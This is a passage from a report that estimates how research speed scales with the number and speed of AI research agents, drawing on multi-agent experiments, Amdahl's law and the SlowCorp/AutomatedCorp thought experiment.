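A single company with shared records can assign each AI copy something different, so the copies need not choose their work independently and could duplicate less than human scientists do. Rival scientists can't easily divide up the work, since 80 per cent of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey said they rarely or never circulated findings before publication.

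Making information available does not by itself prevent duplication. When the US patent office began to publish applications earlier, later applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15 per cent, according to a study Clancy cites. AI copies can search such records far more thoroughly than a busy inventor, but someone still has to decide which of two similar projects should stop.

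Allocation also can't add approaches that the planner hasn't thought of. In the first table, it raises the number of approaches tried by 5 per cent with 100 researchers and by 58 per cent with 1,000, but by almost nothing with 10,000, because that many researchers try nearly every approach even when they work independently. If the planner is another copy of Ava, it will run out of approaches after 100. A company with a very large number of copies would gain more by training different kinds of researchers, or by doing work that opens up new approaches, than by allocating work better.

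Better allocation could raise λ only modestly. The starting value of 0.5 already includes human duplication, and removing all of it would raise λ to about 0.51 if 5 per cent of human projects overlap, or to about 0.6 if 30 per cent do. But λ could fall much further, towards zero, once the copies have exhausted the approaches they can think of. It seems reasonable to keep 0.5 for a tenfold expansion with central allocation, and to use a lower average exponent for a thousandfold expansion unless there is a good reason to expect the number of distinct, promising approaches to grow with the number of copies.

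## Measuring the penalty directly on AI agents

Experiments on AI agents can measure λ without relying on human data. Published experiments imply exponents from about 0.4 to above 1 for teams of up to nine agents. That range is compatible with a λ of 0.5 for a small expansion, but it is weak evidence about a large one. None of the papers reports λ, so the exponents below are this report's calculations from the published figures.

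### Time to a fixed target

The cleanest procedure is to choose a research problem and a target score, give the problem to teams of different sizes, and record how long each team takes to reach the target. Then

λ = log(speed-up) / log(N)

where the speed-up is the time one agent takes divided by the time N agents take. If eight agents finish in a third of the time, λ is log 3 / log 8, or 0.53.

The method works even if the problem gets harder as the agents make progress. Suppose the target requires effective work E. One agent needs a time proportional to E, and N agents need a time proportional to E / N^λ. Dividing the first time by the second cancels E, and with it the difficulty exponent β, leaving N^λ.

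Most experimenters instead stop every team at the same moment and compare scores, but the gap in scores depends on both λ and how quickly further gains get harder. Suppose eight agents score 7.5 points more than one. If each doubling of effective work adds 5 points, the team did 1.5 more doublings of work than the single agent, and λ is 0.5. If each doubling adds only 2.5 points, the team did three more doublings, and λ is 1. The final scores are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the experimenter has to know how long one agent would need to gain the extra 7.5 points.

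If the target is too easy, the first experiment may reach it before extra agents can help. If it lies just above the point where a lone agent gets stuck, almost any team will look extremely fast by comparison. Some runs will never reach the target, and excluding them makes small teams look better than they are, because small teams fail more often.

Equipment matters too. In *Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents research ways to train language models, the agents spent 87 per cent of their time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6 per cent reasoning. Doubling the agents and the chips together in such a system would mostly test the chips. If experiment compute grows in proportion to N, the formula from the first section gives a measured exponent of

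λ × α + (1 − α)

If the labour share is 0.55, as in Greenblatt's model, a measured exponent of 0.7 corresponds to a λ of only 0.45. A good experiment would therefore vary the number of agents and the number of chips separately, which hardly anyone has done.

### Independent runs and cooperating teams

The simplest way to use N agents is to run them separately and keep the best result. The speed-up then depends on how much the completion time varies by chance. Suppose a problem takes one hour of unavoidable work plus a wait for a breakthrough, which is equally likely at any moment and takes three hours on average. One agent needs four hours on average. The fastest of eight needs about 1.4 hours, so λ is 0.51. The fastest of 64 needs about 1.05 hours, which lowers the average λ to 0.32. No number of agents can finish in less than an hour.

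Independent runs do worse when a project needs many breakthroughs. If it needs ten in a row and each takes an agent a day on average, one agent needs ten days and the fastest of eight independent agents needs about six, because hardly any run is lucky on all ten. That gives a λ of about 0.25. If the agents share each breakthrough as soon as one makes it, the team needs 1.25 days and λ is 1.

So a λ estimated from independent runs can't be used as the λ for cooperating agents. It is usually a lower bound on that λ, although cooperation has its own drawbacks, and agents that read each other's work may all pursue the same bad idea.

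### Machine-learning competitions

The most detailed data come from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta, 2026). It tested agents on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given dataset. Teams of one, two, four or eight agents, each with its own GPU, worked for 72 hours. A central program stored every solution and repeatedly assigned agents to improve a good one or combine two. Each team's score was its percentile on the human leaderboard.

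| Team (all using Gemini 3.0 Pro) | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 cooperating agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 cooperating agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 independent agents | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents took 3 hours to reach the level that one agent reached in 24. An eightfold speed-up from four agents gives an exponent of 1.5, which would mean a bonus for working in parallel. But going from four agents to eight added nothing after 72 hours, so the exponent for the last doubling is about zero at that level. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so neither exponent is precise.

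Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the bonus to the variety of a team's search. A lone agent can settle on a mediocre approach and keep refining it, while a team starts with several different approaches. At equal GPU-hours, the eight agents were slightly behind the single agent at first but 7.5 points ahead after 144 GPU-hours. The gain is real, but part of it may come from running the single agent poorly.

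They also fitted a formula to all the results:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

Here P is the percentile, t is the time in hours, and the logarithms are to base 10. Solving the equation for the time at which eight agents match one agent gives a speed-up for any target. The next table shows these speed-ups for Gemini 3.0 and for the stronger Gemini 3.1, using the constants that Hambardzumyan and colleagues give for Gemini 3.1.

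| Target: the level one agent reaches in | Eight agents, Gemini 3.0 | Implied exponent | Eight agents, Gemini 3.1 | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.7 hours | 0.70 | 1.1 hours | 0.48 |
| 24 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.10 | 4.9 hours | 0.76 |
| 72 hours | 4.3 hours | 1.35 | 9.5 hours | 0.98 |

The exponent rises with the target because the lone agent slows down so much. After the first day, it needs two more days to gain about six points, and all the time a team saves by avoiding this slowdown counts toward its speedup. Forecasters should probably prefer the earlier targets, where one agent is still making good progress.

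The stronger model has a lower exponent at every target, which fits the earlier argument that λ may fall as AI researchers become more reliable. This is weak evidence, though, because the constants for Gemini 3.1 come from teams of one and two agents, with the term for team size carried over from Gemini 3.0. The resulting fit did predict the scores of an eight-agent team with a typical error of 3.6 points.

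The formula is too smooth to extrapolate safely. After 24 hours, it predicts a gain of about four points from doubling four agents to eight, but the actual gain was 0.6 points. It also implies that the best team size grows with the square root of the GPU-hour budget, so the best team for a hundredfold budget is ten times as large. Hambardzumyan and colleagues caution that this result favoring more agents is specific to their system.

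The result for the eight independent agents depends heavily on the choice of target. They passed the lone agent's 72-hour level within 24 hours, which gives an exponent of at least 0.53. But they barely improved after that, and the cooperating team passed their final score within the first day. This comparison slightly overstates the value of sharing, because each independent agent forgot its own earlier attempts whenever it submitted a solution.

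### Robots and laboratory cycles

The clearest time-to-target figures come from robotics. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) assigned one coding agent to each robot in fleets of one, four and eight. The agents wrote and trained control programs, tested them on the real robots, and copied successful recipes from each other through a shared code repository. Going from one agent to eight cut the time to learn to push a T-shaped block into position from about five hours to two, and the time to learn to insert pins into holes from more than 90 minutes to about 40.

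These speed-ups give exponents of 0.44 and 0.39. The times are rounded, and changing the block-pushing times by up to half an hour and a quarter of an hour could move the 0.44 exponent to anywhere between 0.33 and 0.55.

Xiao and colleagues also found that token use (the amount of text the agents read and wrote per minute) grew roughly in proportion to the fleet up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight. Agents in teams spent more of their time summarising each other's work and less operating their robots. Coordination overhead thus grew faster than the number of agents, which is the kind of growth that lowers λ.

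Each new agent also brought a new robot. With a labour share of 0.55, the extra robots alone should have given an exponent of 0.45, so the agents would appear to have contributed nothing. More likely, the agents repeated each other's robot trials, in which case λ should apply to the equipment as well. The labour share for robot experiments may also differ from the one for AI software.

*AutoScientists* (2026) gives a projection for teams that organise their own research. To reach similar quality, a team of two agents needed about 26 cycles, a team of four about 10, and a team of nine about 8, with each agent calling its model once per cycle. As in the Kaggle results, the gain is large up to four agents and small after that.

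| Experiment | Growth in agents | Speed-up | Implied exponent | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, block pushing | 1 to 8 | 2.5 | 0.44 | one robot per agent |
| Xiao and colleagues, pin insertion | 1 to 8 | at least 2.25 | at least 0.39 | one robot per agent |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 | 1 to 8 | 4.3 to 16.6 | 0.70–1.35 | one GPU per agent |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 | 1 to 8 | 2.7 to 7.6 | 0.48–0.98 | one GPU per agent |
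| *AutoScientists*, projected | 2 to 4 | 2.6 | 1.38 | assumed never to cause a delay |
| *AutoScientists*, projected | 4 to 9 | 1.25 | 0.28 | assumed never to cause a delay |

The assumption about equipment in the last two rows is optimistic. In a separate test with the team unchanged, going from one GPU to four made each experiment only 2.18 times as fast, which gives an exponent of 0.56 for the GPUs alone.

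### Teams that beat a tired agent

Part of what a team gains may come from fresh starts instead of parallel work. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent, four independent agents, and four agents that could see each other's solutions, with the same total budget for each setup. Three times during each run, the third group had to forget everything except its best solution. All the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the figures are averages of three runs.

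| Task | 1 agent | 4 independent agents | 4 sharing agents that forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHC014, a programming-contest puzzle (thousands of points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Code for a simulated processor (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Frontier-CS Q171, an optimisation problem (points) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| nanochat-autoresearch, training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

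Four independent agents did 21 per cent better than one on the contest puzzle and no better on nanochat-autoresearch, the task closest to AI research. The second result doesn't show that λ is zero, because each of the four agents had only a quarter of the budget. If all the agents were still improving when their budgets ran out, the four matched the single agent in a quarter of the time, and λ would be 1. If they had stopped improving long before then, the final scores don't measure speed. These results can't give an exponent without the time at which each group first reached a given score.

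Luck explains a good deal of the 21 per cent. The single-agent scores varied widely, and the best of the three runs reached 961, almost the same as the four-agent average. A group making four short attempts was less exposed to one bad run than a single agent making one long attempt.

Tan and colleagues found that agents stall as their history grows. On the contest puzzle, the sharing team's edits shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the team first forgot its history. On the processor task, about 70 per cent of the single agents' completed turns produced no new solution. In a further test on the contest puzzle, 30 more attempts improved a stalled single agent's score by 1.6 per cent if it kept its history and by 4.5 per cent if it forgot it. For a stalled sharing team, the gains were 1.4 and 9.2 per cent.

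Forgetting therefore helps a lone agent too, so an experiment that compares a team with fresh context to a single agent with stale context will overestimate λ. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) also suggests this. On randomly drawn programming tasks, parallel agents raised the cost severalfold but the final score only slightly. The paper links this small gain to more checking, fresh context and better-divided code. A single agent could get at least the first two by checking its work for longer and starting new sessions.

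### Sharing results and dividing roles

λ also depends on how a team works together. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, compared three ways to organise four agents: working independently, sharing experience, and sharing experience with a different research role for each agent. The task was to speed up small programs that run on GPUs, and each agent had one hour. The table gives the running time of the best program in milliseconds, so lower is better.

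| Program and model | Independent | Sharing | Sharing and roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1P63, GPT-6-Astra | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| L2P71, GPT-6-Astra | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| L3P10, GPT-6-Astra | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| L3P19, GPT-6-Astra | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| L1P63, GPT-5.6-Luna | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| L2P71, GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| L3P19, GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

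Sharing alone helped GPT-6-Astra on every program. The weaker GPT-5.6-Luna failed on one program however the team was organised, and sharing alone made it worse on two of the other three. A finding that holds for one program design can mislead an agent working on another, so Zhou and colleagues required agents to pass on the conditions of each test along with the result. They also limited how widely the leader could spread unsolved problems, to keep the whole team from working on the same one.

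Sharing with roles did best in all seven cases, beating independent work by 1.9 to 27.5 per cent. There were no repeated runs, so the small differences may be noise. The results can't be used to estimate λ, because every team had four agents. They suggest that a λ measured on a badly organised team is too low, and that a company could raise λ by improving what Trammell calls parallelization technology.

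### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) is the broadest comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now old. Each team had the same token budget as a single agent, so its members had to share that budget.

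Teams of agents performed between 70 per cent worse and 81 per cent better than a single agent. The best result came on financial analysis, where one agent could study regulation and news, a second could read company filings and a third could assess the effect on operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. The worst came on planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and finished in three turns. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

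| Team structure | Average turns per task | Extra turns compared with one agent | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | – |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58% | 0.48 |
| Agents that debate | 26.1 | 263% | 0.50 |
| A coordinator with workers | 27.7 | 285% | 0.41 |
| A coordinator, with workers who also talk to each other | 44.3 | 515% | 0.46 |

Even an overhead of 285 per cent would not lower λ if it were the same for every team size. Kim and colleagues estimate that total turns grow roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72, so each agent would take more turns as the team grows. However, they fitted this to averages for the five structures in the table, with at most four agents in each, so the estimate probably reflects the effects of debate and coordinators more than the effect of team size.

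The redundancy figures are also hard to use because Kim and colleagues define redundancy as the average similarity of the agents' outputs, but elsewhere describe it as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. If the figures are shares of subtasks, nearly half the work was duplicated, but if they measure similarity, much of that similarity could come from a shared topic, as it did in the *Artificial Hivemind* data.

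λ varies greatly between tasks, which matters for forecasting because AI research includes both tasks that are easy to divide among agents, such as testing 50 settings of a training method, and tasks that often aren't, such as tracing why one training run failed. A company with more agents can move them to the tasks that divide, but the other tasks will then delay a growing share of its projects.

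### Is there a best team size?

A few studies report that performance rises with team size and then falls. A power law would be the wrong formula if this pattern were general, but the best-known examples don't show that it is.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight agents discuss exam questions. For the larger models they tested, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of agents grew. In one experiment on abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 61 per cent with two agents to 73 per cent with four, then fell to 65 per cent with eight. The researchers kept the length of the text constant by adding filler, so longer conversations do not explain the fall.

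The fall from 73 to 65 per cent, though, is a difference of four answers out of 51, since there were 17 questions, each asked three times. More importantly, the agents took turns instead of working in parallel, and each read everything said before. Eight agents took eight times as many turns as one, so the experiment tests whether a longer discussion improves an answer.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for Brooks's law in teams of one to 32 agents building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the optimal number. But total token use kept rising with team size, and an agent may use few tokens because it has little to do. The team-size test didn't measure completion time or quality, so it can't show that eight agents were more productive than four or 16. They also designed a team modelled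 on Brooks's surgical team, which matched other designs closely in quality and token use but took longer to finish.

The turning point was at eight agents or fewer in both studies, but this agreement is probably a coincidence, because one measured correct answers from a discussion and the other measured tokens. The flattening after four agents in the Kaggle results is better evidence that λ falls early, although the score did not clearly drop.

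### Dozens to thousands of agents

Larger controlled experiments are expensive. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes about 95,000 agent-hours of tests, including teams of 16 to 100 agents that shared results through a forum. On one task, a single team of 100 needed 140 high-end GPUs for 12 hours, so the experimenters ran teams of 64 and 100 at most twice per task. With a λ of 0.5, going from 64 agents to 100 would speed up the work by only 25 per cent, which two runs of each size could easily miss. Comparing ten agents with 100 also includes the effect of a different forum index, because agents in teams of up to ten saw a full index of the posts, while those in teams of 64 or 100 saw the newest 100 titles and whatever they had not yet read.

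AI laboratories have run far larger groups of agents, but to solve problems rather than to measure λ. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two mathematical results from the summer of 2026. An Anthropic model coordinated about sixty agents and generated more than 600 initial ideas. It raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros on the critical line from about 42 per cent to more than 66 per cent. OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a solution can become infinite in finite time when a smooth external force drives the fluid.

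Neither account includes a run with fewer agents on the same problem. If λ was 0.5 at every number of agents, a single OpenAI agent would have needed 100 times as long as the original run, or about a year. With a λ of 0.3 it would have needed two months, and with 0.8 about 16 years. OpenAI could narrow the estimate of λ by giving the same problem to 100 agents. At a λ of 0.5 they would need 880 hours, or about five weeks, and would use a tenth as many agent-hours as the original run.

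These deployments show that thousands of agents can contribute to one project without bringing it to a halt, but not how many of the ten thousand were useful.

### What small teams on short tasks leave out

An exponent measured on eight agents covers only three of the 20 doublings in a millionfold expansion. In the random-choice example from the previous section, the exponent fell from 0.82 to 0.20 within one tenfold step, when the researchers ran out of different approaches. Eight similar copies would rarely run out of them.

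In most of these experiments, every agent produces a complete solution and a program picks the best one. A company would have to merge a thousand partial changes into one model, and the experiments leave out much of that work. They also last only hours or days, so they involve little of the waiting that a chain of long training runs would cause.

Automatic scoring also removes the time people would spend reviewing results. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran groups of agents in several scientific fields and estimate that they would need months to review what the agents produced in a few weeks. If people have to judge which results are sound, more agents may only lengthen the queue for review. The choice of score can even reverse a result. In *AI-Supervisor* (2026), agents looked for gaps in existing research and kept those on which they agreed. As the team grew from one agent to seven, the number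 of gaps per task fell from 6.2 to 3.9 because agreement became harder, while the quality of the best gap hardly changed. Using the number of gaps as the score would make λ negative, but that number is plainly not what anyone wants to measure.

Some of the omissions make the measured exponents too low. The teams used simple tools that nobody had spent years improving, and they had no time to adapt to their size. Contests with public solutions could make the exponents too high. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that a longer search may simply give a model more chances to recall a winning Kaggle entry. Adding agents also adds chances to recall one.

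These experiments therefore support keeping 0.5 for an expansion of up to about tenfold, rather than raising it. The robot results are slightly below that value, and the higher Kaggle results come from experiments that also added GPUs and used a weak single-agent baseline. For a thousandfold expansion, the choice still rests on indirect evidence.

### Trammell's two tests

Trammell proposes giving ever larger populations of agents a well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed period. His example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model. According to *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), the goal is to reduce the model's prediction error to a set level on eight GPUs as quickly as possible. The experimenter would look for the population size at which new agents mostly duplicate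 work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes, and so how quickly parallelization technology can improve.

A fixed period brings back the problem of rising difficulty. The experimenter can easily fix this by recording when each population first reaches a series of training times, say 10, 20 and 30 per cent below the starting record, and using each of these training times as a target. Running each population once with a fixed pool of GPUs and once with one GPU per agent would separate λ from the effect of experiment compute.

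Noise is harder to deal with. *Prime Agent* (2026) used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps, and averaged eight training runs for each record. Even so, changing the software that ran the agents had little effect on the final records compared with the noise. A test of λ would need several complete repetitions at every population size. The agents may also remember past records, which are public, so it would be safer to start from a record that was set after the model's training data ends or to change the task.

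Trammell's other test uses the history of the speedrun, rather than agents, to find out whether past improvements were separable or depended on each other. Separable improvements could have been discovered at the same time, but those that work only in combination could probably have been found only in sequence. One way to check is to add each improvement to the original program on its own. If a change saves 10 per cent of the training time both there and in the final program, it did not need the others. If it saves nothing until an earlier change is in place, it depends on that change.

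The longest such chain would give an estimate of serial depth. Suppose the record took 50 equally difficult improvements, and the longest chain contains ten. One researcher would need 50 steps, and no team could finish in fewer than ten, so the speed-up could be at most fivefold, however many copies a company ran. The real limit could be lower, because someone may have thought of an improvement only after seeing an earlier one succeed, even if it works without the earlier one. The limit could also be higher, if a better-informed team would have reached the same training time through a shorter chain of improvements.

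## Valuing faster thinking separately from more copies

Doubling the speed of AI researchers is worth more than doubling their number, because a faster researcher sees each result sooner and can use it to choose the next step. The formula s × N^λ therefore gives speed an exponent of 1. But waiting for experiments limits the benefit. If 20 per cent of calendar time is spent on waiting that nobody can shorten, thinking 30 times faster makes the research only about 4.4 times faster overall. Faster thinking also uses chips that could run more copies, and at a λ of 0.5 the trade is currently close to break-even.

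### Learning from each result

Suppose a training run fails because of one of the last 1,024 changes to the code. A researcher can test the code as it stood after any of these changes, which shows whether the fault was introduced by then or later. Each test takes an hour, nearly all of it the researcher's own work. One researcher working alone halves the number of possible causes with each test and finds the fault in ten hours.

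| Researchers | Time to find the fault | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at human speed | 10 hours | – |
| 10 at human speed | 3 hours | 3.3 |
| 1,023 at human speed | 1 hour | 10 |
| 1 at 10 times human speed | 1 hour | 10 |
| 1 at 1,023 times human speed | 35 seconds | 1,023 |

Ten researchers can test ten points at once and cut the list to an eleventh of its length, so they need three rounds. They never repeat a test and hardly need to talk to each other, yet λ is only 0.52. With 1,023 researchers it falls to 0.33. Most of their tests are useless because they must choose them before seeing each other's results. The fast researcher makes the same ten well-chosen tests as the slow one, just sooner.

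Speed also doesn't add coordination overhead, since a faster team has no more links between members than a slower team of the same size.

An exponent of 1 does assume that a researcher who keeps working keeps making progress. In the forgetting experiments in the previous section, agents stalled as their history grew, and a faster agent would have stalled sooner. Ten years of thought from someone stuck on a bad idea is worth less than ten years of ordinary research. A company could deal with this by running several fast copies and restarting them often, so the problem is more a reason to avoid relying on a single copy than an argument against speed.

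### Amdahl's law

Suppose a researcher takes 35 days to develop an idea. They spend 28 days thinking, coding and interpreting results, and seven days waiting for three tests of increasing size, which take one, two and four days. A researcher who thinks and works 30 times as fast would finish that work in less than a day but still wait seven days for the tests. The total would fall to 7.9 days, which is 4.4 times as fast.

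This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Here w is the share of the original time that goes on waiting. However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/w.

| Share of time spent waiting | 10 times faster thinking | 30 times | 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
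| 1% | 9.2 | 23 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 12 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The law applies most strictly when each idea depends on the one before. If the ideas are independent, the fast researcher can work on others while waiting. With eight under way at once, it would finish about one a day instead of one every eight days. But running eight sets of tests at once would take far more experiment compute.

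A forecast that includes the labour share α already allows for some waiting. With Greenblatt's α of 0.55, thinking 30 times faster raises the pace 6.5 times, and the pace keeps rising without limit as s increases. Applying both α and w to the same delay would count it twice. α should cover time spent waiting for chips to become free, since more chips would remove that wait, and w should cover the time an experiment takes however many chips it gets.

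### What AI researchers wait for

In an interview, AI researcher Sholto Douglas described his work as a cycle of coming up with an idea, testing it at different scales and working out what went wrong. A reader quoted the interview in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland. Douglas said that changes which help a small model can hurt a large one, so researchers can't simply skip the larger tests. Researchers also use each result to decide whether to run the next test, which gives AI research much of its serial depth.

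The reader guessed that companies usually test new training algorithms with at least a hundredth of the computation used in the final training run. If the final run takes 100 days, a test of that size takes one day on all the chips, or ten days on a tenth of them. A company that runs ten such tests at once therefore has to wait ten days for the results.

Full training runs take longer, and another reader pointed out that pretraining, the main stage of training, normally takes more than a week for a leading model. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI researcher that took about 10^28 operations to train. At the processing speed their other figures imply, ten million H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) would need about 12 days, so at most about 30 such runs could be done one after another in a year, however fast the researchers thought. Smaller experiments would need much less computing power as algorithms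 improved. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that a model roughly as good as GPT-4 might then take a week to train on 100 H100s.

The w in Amdahl's law has to come from a laboratory that works at human speed. The share of time that today's AI agents spend waiting is a poor estimate of it, because waiting takes up a larger share once thinking is fast. The agents in *Athanor*, described in the previous section, reasoned so little between jobs that even infinitely fast reasoning would have saved less than 4 per cent of their time. In the 35-day example, waiting rises from 20 to 88 per cent of the time at 30 times human speed. Using 88 per cent as w would wrongly suggest that moving from human to AI researchers could speed up the work by at most 14 per cent.

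Researchers can also shorten the wait. In the same example, running all three tests at once would cut it from seven days to four and raise the speed-up from 4.4 to 7.1. Doing so wastes compute whenever the smallest test would have ruled the idea out.

Another way is to aim for a smaller final model, which makes every test shorter. In the discussion of the post, Greenblatt suggested that automated researchers could aim for a training run of about 10^25 operations. He estimated that this would use about 1,000 times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of progress in algorithms. A critic doubted that small models can replace large ones in research, since experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could hardly have led to today's reasoning models. Both points seem right, so smaller experiments probably work for some kinds of research but not others.

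### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Few people have a reliable intuition about researchers who think 50 times faster than they do. In their post, Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
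| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | median at a leading AI company | a mix, as in a company that hired quickly | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by 200,000 AI copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person. This speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, and some allowance for better coordination and for passing easy work to weaker models. The copies therefore think less than 17 times as fast as a person.

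Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If so, NormalCorp makes progress at least ten times as fast. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp brings the same 50-fold gain in time and a larger gain in staff, so he expects it to speed up progress by at least another factor of ten, with a best guess of about 20.

The staff numbers already allow for a parallelization penalty that gets worse with size. NormalCorp has five times as many researchers as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. Treating these two increases as equally valuable implies a λ of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000.

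One reader still thought 10 more likely than 20, because 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt replied that the copies are also faster and more capable. He pointed out that at a λ of 0.4, 50 times as many workers give only about a fivefold speed-up (50^0.4 is 4.8), far less than the 50-fold gain in speed.

The formula from the first section gives a similar answer. With α at 0.55, λ at 0.4 and experiment compute fixed, the extra speed multiplies the pace by 8.6 and the extra copies multiply it by 2.4, for a total of about 20. This isn't independent support for Greenblatt's estimate, since the α is also his. But it does show that his estimate depends little on the number of copies, because the multiplier would still be 8.6 if the extra copies added nothing.

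The strongest objection came from a reader who asked what SlowCorp's staff would do with 625,000 H100s each. Laboratories have built their methods around their present ratio of labour to compute and can't change them quickly. SlowCorp would therefore do badly partly because it has too little labour and partly because its methods don't suit its situation. A company that had always had so little labour would have designed training runs that finish in a day and automated far more of its experiments. AutomatedCorp would benefit from having more labour, but it would get no corresponding benefit from better-suited methods, so SlowCorp's failure exaggerates what AutomatedCorp would gain.

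Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate a similar worry, that a company may have balanced its spending so that losing labour hurts much more than gaining it helps. In the same way, a farmer with plenty of land loses most of the wheat if the water supply falls a hundredfold, but gains little if it rises a hundredfold. They reply that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, so research evidently works over a wide range of ratios of computing power to labour. They add that companies can't simply pay for faster or much better staff, so nothing has pushed human speed towards an ideal balance.

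The objector answered that this growth was gradual and gave the field time to adapt. This seems correct, and it makes SlowCorp's terrible week weak evidence about AutomatedCorp. But it doesn't show that AutomatedCorp would be slow, since the objector conceded that AutomatedCorp's staff would have ample time to redesign their methods.

Another argument in the post avoids the problem of sudden change with a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have as much computing power. To them, a human laboratory would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. If they concluded that faster thinking would barely help, they would presumably be wrong, so we should hesitate before concluding the same about ourselves. But nobody knows how fast the aliens' research would go once they had adapted to thinking slowly, and the objector gave up trying to imagine such a world.

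Waiting is probably a bigger problem for the estimate of 20. By Amdahl's law, a 20-fold speed-up is impossible if more than 5 per cent of NormalCorp's year is waiting that nobody can shorten. A month-long training run would take more than four years of the AutomatedCorp researchers' own time. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any advantage from having more years to run the machines, but this is hard to do. One reader imagined a different SlowCorp, whose staff work one four-hour session a year for 50 years and whose chips run between sessions. This company seemed likely to get much more done than the original, although its staff have about the same time to think. Much of the intuition that SlowCorp would fail may therefore come from unfinished training runs rather than slow thinking.

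### Trading copies for speed

The discussion so far has ignored that a company with a fixed number of chips can run either many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. They can read the parameters once for a whole batch of copies. A large batch produces more text in total, but each copy waits longer for its next token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) compares this to the choice between a bus and a race car. The premium "fast modes" that AI companies sell rely on the same trade-off and need no secret hardware, according to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026).

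Suppose that running each copy s times as fast cuts the number of copies by a factor of s^θ. If θ is 1, the chips produce as much text as before. If θ is 2, doubling the speed leaves a quarter of the copies and half of the total text. Effective labour then changes by a factor of

s × (s^(−θ))^λ = s^(1 − λθ)

This factor is above 1 when θ is below 1/λ. With θ at 2 and λ at 0.4, the exponent is 0.2, so running copies ten times as fast raises effective labour by 58 per cent, even though it leaves only a hundredth as many copies. With λ at 0.6, the exponent is −0.2, and the same change lowers effective labour by 37 per cent. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed.

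| λ | Break-even θ | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 | θ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | +32% | +15% | +3% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | +19% | 0 | −13% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | +7% | −13% | −26% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | −13% | −34% | −47% |

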